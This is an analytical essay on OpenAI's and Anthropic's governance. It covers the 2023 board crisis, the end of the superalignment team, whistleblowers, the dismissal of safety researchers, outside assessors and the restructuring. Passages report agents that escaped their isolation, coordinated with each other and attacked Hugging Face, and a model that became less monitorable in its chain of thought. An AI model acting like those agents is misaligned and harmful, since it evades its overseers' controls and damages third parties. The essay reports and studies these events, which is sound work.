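The share sale must have influenced some of the employees who signed the letter. Nearly everyone at OpenAI was about to have a chance to sell shares for cash, and the board put that chance in doubt. But signing also fits several other motives, which are hard to separate because nearly everyone signed. If half the staff had signed, one could check whether the signers held more shares than the rest. With only about 23 people holding out, that comparison would show little.

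The threat to leave is also ambiguous evidence of the employees' motives. Carrying it out would have left the signers with shares in an almost empty company, which suggests that they cared about more than money. But an employee who expected the directors to give in could have signed to save the share sale. The resignations on Friday are better evidence against the money explanation, because those employees quit when nobody knew whether the board would back down.

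Fear of collapse could have produced the letter even without a share sale. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Each signature made this fear more reasonable. Someone who would have stayed at OpenAI under Shear had much less reason to stay if 700 colleagues were leaving, whatever they thought of Altman. Public lists of names also create social pressure, and a person who refused to sign might have had to work for Altman a week later. So 97% support for the letter doesn't show that 97% of the staff strongly wanted him back.

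Sutskever's vote is the clearest evidence that money alone does not explain what happened. He voted to remove Altman even though doing so put a fortune at risk, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. In May 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, he put his stake at about $7 billion. The same proportion of the company would have been worth roughly $700 million at the price of the 2023 share sale. His actual stake in 2023 may have been larger or smaller, as his lawyer stopped him from giving a figure in his deposition.

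He gave a different reason for changing sides. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court, according to the Observer, and he called the reversal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Saving the company also protected the value of his shares, so his reversal alone would tell us little about his motives. Together with his earlier vote, it suggests that he cared greatly about OpenAI's survival and had badly misjudged how the removal would affect it.

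Money probably made the revolt faster and broader, but it seems unlikely to have been enough on its own. Firing an unpopular chief executive could have threatened the same share sale without leading 747 people to offer to follow him to another company.

### The limits of a legal power

OpenAI's directors could choose the chief executive, but they could not make employees work for that person. Employees had no vote on Altman's removal, but they could force the board to reverse it by threatening to quit, and in 2023 they did. Sutskever, who was on the board, had doubted in 2017 that the ability to leave would give anyone much power once the company was close to AGI.

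Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave OpenAI believable. Employees who resign one at a time lose their colleagues, their projects and often some of their pay, so a company can usually survive a protest. With Nadella's offer, OpenAI's staff could imagine leaving together and continuing much the same work. Microsoft also had rights in OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the court that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear." Microsoft was an investor with no vote, but it could give the staff somewhere to go, partly because earlier boards had accepted its money and shared the technology in return.

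Directors without shares could more easily decide to remove Altman because they had little money at stake. But the decision could last only if the people who did have money at stake cooperated, and they had not agreed to put the mission ahead of the company's survival. Some thought the two were the same thing. The directors might have done better by securing Murati's public support, checking the memo and waiting a few weeks for the share sale to close. Altman's 2015 plan to pay researchers in shares unrelated to their work would also have given staff less to lose. None of this would have removed the staff's loyalty to Altman, and waiting would have increased the risk of a leak.

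The nonprofit kept its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but new board members now held that right. In texts later shown to jurors, Nadella and Altman discussed who should join the board. Those who considered using the same power later, as safety staff left and ownership changed, knew that the first removal had not lasted.

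## What happens to a commitment when the people who care most about it leave?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, one of the most specific safety promises the company had made. Teams at an AI lab compete for computing power, so keeping the promise would leave less for other teams. Sutskever lost his seat on OpenAI's board that November. By the end of May 2024, he and Leike had both resigned and OpenAI had closed the team.

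### A fifth of what?

OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the total tripled every year, for example, the committed amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

The promise covered "the next four years", which could mean either that the team could use that fifth for the whole period or that it had a fixed budget to spend by the end. If it was a fixed budget, a team spending it evenly would have used only about 20% of it by May 2024. OpenAI also did not say whether safety work by other teams would count.

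Fortune reported that May, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to 20%. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because he put his name to it, but he gave no amounts. A commenter in the forum thread *The number of safety focussed researchers employed by OpenAI is dropping rapidly* wrote that this news and the resignations had cut their estimate of OpenAI's core safety work, probably by more than half. That is one person's guess, but a lab that recruits worried researchers by promising them resources has reason to care about such guesses.

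### The team closes

Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company moved the team's work into other research groups and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment. Schulman left in August. OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its own directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. When Goldman asked about the departures that month, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In their replies, neither Altman nor the spokesperson said how much computing power OpenAI had supplied.

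The chip shortage came first, then the leaders' resignations, then the team's closure. Leike's resignation therefore can't have caused the shortage, though it probably made the team easier to close. Sutskever's loss of his board seat may have contributed to both the shortage and the closure, because an ally on the board would have helped the team compete for chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. These are one former employee's estimates, and it is hard to say how unusual the loss was without knowing the usual turnover at AI labs. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

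OpenAI's researchers had no vote on the pledge, but their departures may have changed opinion inside the company. Kokotajlo said that what counts as a reasonable view there depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. When worried researchers leave, those who remain hear fewer objections and may sincerely become more confident that winning the race is good for humanity.

Leike's remark about products supports the motive explanation. Competition could also have contributed, because rivals were improving their models and OpenAI had a limited number of chips. The belief explanation has the least support, since OpenAI didn't argue that the research needed less computing power than it had thought. Whatever the reason, OpenAI could let the promise lapse without anyone else's consent.

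### Vested shares and silence

William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. He announced it on a forum without explaining why and answered "no comment" when asked, according to *OpenAI exodus*.

Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff and refused to negotiate over them.

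OpenAI began withdrawing these terms in May 2024, after the press reported on them and staff objected. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but the threat of losing equity can be enough to keep people quiet.

Saunders had planned to leave quietly, partly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. The agreement was meant to prevent criticism, but it helped persuade him to speak out because it "broke my trust completely".

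Saunders also saw that the agreements could undermine OpenAI's internal safety checks, because the company could dismiss a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then use that person's shares as leverage to stop them from telling the public or the government about the dispute. Outsiders depend on dissenters like this to learn whether a company is keeping a promise.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies to stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other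 channels had failed. They argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

The headline of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points to the main weakness of the whistleblowers' letter. Its signers gave few details of what the companies had done wrong, partly because of the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about. Six of the eleven signers from OpenAI also withheld their names.

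The letter reached lawmakers. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited press coverage of the insiders' warnings when they wrote to Altman that year. Saunders and Kokotajlo supported a California bill, SB 1047, which would have protected employees who reported serious dangers even if their company had broken no law. The governor vetoed it, but SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects some whistleblowers. None of these efforts restored the superalignment researchers' computing power.

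### A limit won by arguing inside

Saunders's account also contains some of the best evidence for staying. In late 2023 OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The top level, "Critical", covered abilities such as creating a biological weapon that could kill millions. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew had reached that level, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one.

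Saunders and several others argued for a promise not to release models at the top two risk levels unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made the promise, and Saunders gives the company credit for it. He remained uneasy because the chief executive would still decide whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the advisory group.

Many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in that discussion had left by the time he wrote about it. OpenAI had also moved the head of the Preparedness team to other work, for reasons Saunders found unclear. In April 2025 the company revised the framework. It stopped tracking persuasion as a main category of danger and added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

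In this case, the commitment's defenders left before it weakened, as one would expect if their absence mattered. But competition explains the new clause about other developers at least as well as their departure does, and they might have lost the argument even if they had stayed.

Arguing from inside a company also fails sometimes. In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents caused a serious security incident.

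### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

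Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). After four months he had probably earned less of it than a long-serving colleague, but it could still have been worth a lot because the company was close to going public. Giving it up is evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

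Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Others wanted a mandatory off switch or a special committee on AI. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

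Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this. That summer's security incidents had already alarmed the public, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) lists them among his reasons for resigning. He gave lawmakers a named insider who had made a personal sacrifice to speak. Anthropic had dropped the pause pledge from its risk policy before he left, so his departure can't have caused that change.

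Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with the warning but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied to him that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that this "could happen in the next few years". By replying, they showed that at least some staff could warn the public without resigning, and they made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled man. But someone who believes this needs a further reason to stay, such as thinking that the work will go worse without them.

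Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni stayed at OpenAI until it dismissed them. "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else," they wrote in October 2026. An outside critic cannot do that work on an unreleased model. They said they had been free at OpenAI to raise concerns, disagree openly and consult outside experts, and they urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission". By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that July for tools to slow AI down, so they left many sympathetic colleagues behind.

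Saunders, by contrast, says leaving is the safest default for people who are cut off from information and power and don't trust those in charge. Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good at OpenAI but regrets not leaving sooner. An insider who can get a clause into a policy, as Saunders did, gives up a lot by resigning, but one whose objections change nothing may have more influence outside.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

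On 1 October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of that summer's security incident. OpenAI gave two outside groups access to internal records for that investigation. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

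The letter and the three researchers' posts give these accounts:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, the technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent |
| Balesni, who worked on agreements between companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
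| Wang, who co-led work on structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026), and told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator.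 It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

According to later reports, the more specific reason was that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, the other group in the investigation. The setting could have been an attempt to hide a leak or an ordinary habit among people who worry about security, and it doesn't show what they sent. The three say they shared no confidential information and deny being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's models.

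Several points remain in dispute: what the researchers disclosed, if anything; whether the rules were clear when they acted; and whether OpenAI would have treated other staff the same way. Employers often have legal reasons to say little in public about people they have dismissed. But Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. Concern for his privacy wouldn't explain that, though fear of a lawsuit might. Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and the company may have enforced it more strictly because their work was inconvenient.

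In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account, in which he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security and OpenAI told him that he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent it. OpenAI later denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. Two disputed cases are too few to establish a policy of punishing critics, but they may be enough to make an employee hesitate to contact an outsider.

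Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of a dangerous plan. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", as Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted in a letter that month. Korbak had been looking for the cause of the decline, and Balesni was trying to get companies to promise not to let it go further. The models had therefore become harder to monitor before the dismissals, but the dismissals may have damaged the effort to turn a shared worry into a commitment.

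On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. As members of the minority party, they couldn't force him to agree, but they had taken up a commitment that the three could no longer defend from inside the company.

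### The promise of outside assessors

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's pledge and public alarm seem to have prompted this promise, although competition is usually cited as a reason for dropping safety promises.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside auditors could see. But METR was one of the four groups that OpenAI named on 16 November, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

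The fear about access was better founded. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with employees who contact them but whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

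Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since few employees have to work without the company chat and with a list of approved colleagues. The promise shrank after the dismissals, but the timing alone doesn't show that the dismissals were the cause. Altman had made the pledge during a public scare, and the company may have realised only afterwards how much it was unwilling to show.

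Korbak could no longer argue for wider access in meetings at OpenAI, so he argued for it in public. He called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He knew from the summer's investigation what outside evaluators need, but he can now check whether they are getting it only from what they and OpenAI choose to publish.

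## Who could change OpenAI's mission and ownership, and who could stop them?

Altman could narrow his pledge on outside assessors without asking anyone. OpenAI's mission and ownership were harder to change, because the company grew out of a charity, and a state attorney general can go to court when a charity strays from its purpose. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had removed the limit on its investors' profits and cut the mission statement in its tax filings to one sentence. It had also tried and failed to end the nonprofit's control of the company.

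### The Charter and the profit cap

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. Its most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify.

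How much a person gives up by keeping this promise depends on what they want. Someone who only wants AGI to go well loses little by helping a careful rival build it, but an investor would have to stop competing just when winning was worth the most.

The profit cap dates from 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

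The nonprofit's board could rewrite the Charter on its own. The cap on investors' returns was part of OpenAI's agreements with them, but they had no reason to oppose removing it, since they could then earn more. The nonprofit would lose its claim to profits above the cap, so protecting the cap fell mainly to its board. After the crisis of November 2023, most of the directors who had been willing to confront management were gone.

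### Did OpenAI drop the word "safely"?

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax filing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings and found that OpenAI cut almost the entire statement in the 2024 one.

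The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a mission that still includes safe development, but the OpenAI Foundation's website gives a shorter version that doesn't mention safety.

| Document | Mission | Is safety in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No, though the next sentence promises to attempt "safe and beneficial AGI" |
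| Tax filing for 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Yes |
| Tax filing for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No |
| Delaware's description, October 2025 | The same, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology" | Yes |
| Foundation's website, 2026 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No |

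The reports are right about the tax filing, but OpenAI was already using the short wording in 2018. The nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and the 2025 deal with California left it unchanged. The deleted words about financial return may matter more than "safely", because OpenAI was preparing to offer investors unlimited returns and could hardly keep describing itself as unconstrained by the need to make them.

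### The plan to end nonprofit control

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. In December OpenAI proposed an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate charity. That charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics.

Musk asked a federal court to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, but Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that he lost. In April 2025 twelve former employees argued in a brief in the case that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. The same month, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit but continued his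 own investigation.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, which is plausible, though the office has an interest in saying so. Musk had failed to get an injunction and the former employees had no vote, but Jennings and Bonta could sue on the public's behalf, and even an unsuccessful suit might have delayed the deal for years.

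OpenAI was still defending its plans ten days later, when its lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a freelance journalist's analysis, argues that the letter shows OpenAI was most afraid of anything that would slow its fundraising.

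The restructuring closed in October 2025. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the Foundation's 26% share at $130 billion. Fortune (2025) describes Microsoft's gains and concessions, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) describes the later investments.

| Party | Source of bargaining power | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Power to sue over a charity's purpose and assets | Continued nonprofit control and a set of safety terms |
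| OpenAI Foundation | Existing control and its claim on profits above the cap | About 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors |
| Microsoft | Existing contracts and investment | About 27%, rights to research methods until 2030 or verified AGI, and a $250 billion cloud order; it gave up cloud exclusivity and any rights to consumer hardware |
| Staff and other investors | Labour and money that OpenAI needed | About 47%, with no profit cap |
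| Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, in February 2026 | $110 billion in new money | Shares in the restructured company, without the power to appoint directors |
| Former staff and campaigners | Court briefs, petitions and publicity | No terms of their own, though the nonprofit control they had argued for survived |
| Musk | A lawsuit | No injunction and, later, no damages |

The February investors put in $110 billion when the company was valued at $730 billion before their investment. That alone would shrink a 26% stake to about 22.6%, but it would not weaken the Foundation's control, which comes from a special class of stock called Class N.

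### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

A simplified calculation shows who gained from the end of the cap. Suppose investors and staff could take at most C in total under the old rules, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. If the company produces a total value of V, the nonprofit receives V − C, or nothing if V is below C. With a 26% shareholding it receives 0.26V. The old rules give the nonprofit more when

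V − C > 0.26V,

which means when V is more than about 1.35 times C.

OpenAI has not published C, so this example assumes it is $1 trillion. If the company produces $500 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap and $130 billion under the new rules. If it produces $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion under the new rules. The exchange increased the nonprofit's share of ordinary returns but reduced its share of the extraordinary returns that the cap was designed for.

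Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and one of its aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. But the profit cap also served safety by limiting how much investors could gain from a reckless release. A fair price for the cap does not replace that limit, and the terms the attorneys general published contain no substitute.

### What the attorneys general secured

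The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's conditions largely overlap. Their main safety terms are these:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation otherwise must.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
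- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge.
- The company must publish the Charter and, at least once a year, a report on its progress toward the mission.
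- The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its Class N stock.

Under its memorandum with OpenAI, California can take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot cancel it on its own, as it could a promise on its website. Delaware obtained its terms as a condition of not objecting to the deal, and Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". The public cannot go to court to enforce the memorandum, because it applies only to the two parties that signed it.

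The enforcers had mixed motives too. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside the protection of safety and charitable assets. The memorandum's opening pages discuss jobs and tax revenue at length, and moving either headquarters out of the state requires the same 21 days' notice as a change of control. An attorney general loses nothing when OpenAI delays a model, but California would lose jobs and tax revenue if OpenAI left, which could make a future attorney general more reluctant to press the company hard.

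The notice period is also only a warning. An attorney general who objects still has to persuade a judge.

### How the terms have worked

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Its best evidence that the terms work is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no objections from anyone at the company. This shows that the committee can delay models, but outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted or how much they cost OpenAI.

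A harder test came that summer, when some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

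The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That may be too harsh, since the rule binds directors, and nobody has shown that a director chose money over safety here. An engineer who misjudges an alarm does not break the rule. But the rule covers little unless the committee learns what engineers are doing. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

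OpenAI met its deadline for appointing another nonprofit director who doesn't also sit on the company's board when Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, criticizes the appointment as coming "at the last minute", though by its own count OpenAI had six weeks left. Its stronger objection is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also reports that California is investigating the Hugging Face attack, which should show how closely an outside enforcer is willing to scrutinize OpenAI.

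### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. He wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The jury decided only that he had sued too late and did not rule on the accusations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). A statute of limitations sets how long a person can wait before suing, and the period often starts when they knew, or should have known, about the harm. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it.

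The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise or whether anyone had broken it. OpenAI cannot fairly cite the verdict as proof that it honored its commitments to donors. Musk's response, that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, also goes well beyond what the jury found. In May, both outlets reported that Musk had promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but neither reported that he had filed the appeal.

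The case reveals a weakness in relying on donors to enforce a nonprofit's mission. OpenAI changed in stages, with a capped for-profit arm in 2019 and a plan in 2024 to drop nonprofit control. A donor who sues at an early stage may struggle to show serious harm, while one who waits for the last stage may miss the deadline for suing. Musk ran into versions of both problems. In early 2025 the judge called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch, and in 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

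Musk also had a conflict of interest in enforcing OpenAI's mission because he ran a competitor, xAI. Winning his lawsuit would have protected the charity's purpose, but it would also have severely weakened a rival. OpenAI's countersuit accused him of trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

### Did the changes serve the mission?

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. The company also has a good financial argument. The Foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), which would make it the largest charity in the United States (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). Not For Private Gain, which calls the restructuring a major loss for the public,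 agrees that the shares let the nonprofit start spending sooner. The Foundation also still appoints the company's directors.

Critics answer that the charity has done little with its wealth. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its assets. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, still far below the 5% of assets that US law requires private foundations to distribute annually.

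Critics also doubt that the nonprofit really controls the company. One of them, named Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control is "illusory", since nothing shows that it has ever made the company follow its values. This overstates the case, because the nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgement in 2023 and Kolter's committee has delayed models. But some of the directors who sit on both boards have other financial interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It adds that Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the deal with California. These holdings don't prove that anyone put personal gain ahead of the mission, but they are a reason to want more directors who have no such interests.

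Competition explains the end of the profit cap fairly well, because OpenAI needed enormous sums and investors could choose rivals that offered unlimited returns. It explains the attempt to end nonprofit control less well. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank invested $110 billion four months after OpenAI had agreed to keep that control, so the company could evidently raise money without giving it up. In 2024, before anyone had tested this, its leaders may have sincerely believed that it couldn't. Or the investors may have accepted nonprofit control because they concluded that a nonprofit board so similar to the company's own would rarely get in their way.

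### Which terms survived

| Commitment | What happened | Did an outside enforcer insist on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Survived, after OpenAI had proposed to end it | Yes |
| Mission in the certificate of incorporation | Survived | Yes |
| Safety committee's power to halt releases | Survived, and the committee has delayed models | Yes |
| Promise to assist a careful rival | Still in the Charter, but untested | Partly |
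| Profit cap | Gone | No |
| "Safely" and "unconstrained" in the tax filing | Gone | No |

With so few commitments, the pattern could partly reflect what OpenAI was willing to concede, since the attorneys general may have insisted on terms it would have accepted anyway. This is unlikely for nonprofit control, because the December 2024 proposal shows that OpenAI planned to end it before they intervened. The safety committee is weaker evidence, because much of the committee's authority came from the nonprofit's board in September 2024, before either deal.

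OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that omit its promise to assist a rival, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted a broader shift in the principles from long-term risk towards economic benefits. Yet the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website that September. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware's terms also require it to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. An attorney general could probably object if OpenAI deleted the promise, but would find it much harder to make the company act on it, because OpenAI judges whether any rival qualifies.

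OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's powers will outlast the listing. Under the memorandum, the Foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give that stock up. The attorneys general would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the stock would change who controls the company. The Foundation's directors would still owe a legal duty to the mission, but nine of the eleven people voting on whether to give up control of the company would also be directors of that company.

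## Did shared motives protect Anthropic's promise to pause?

OpenAI's founders fell out because they wanted different things. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, mostly for the same reasons, so their company is a partial test of whether people with similar aims keep a promise longer. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped this pause pledge in February 2026, without ever having had to stop under it.

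### Leaving OpenAI

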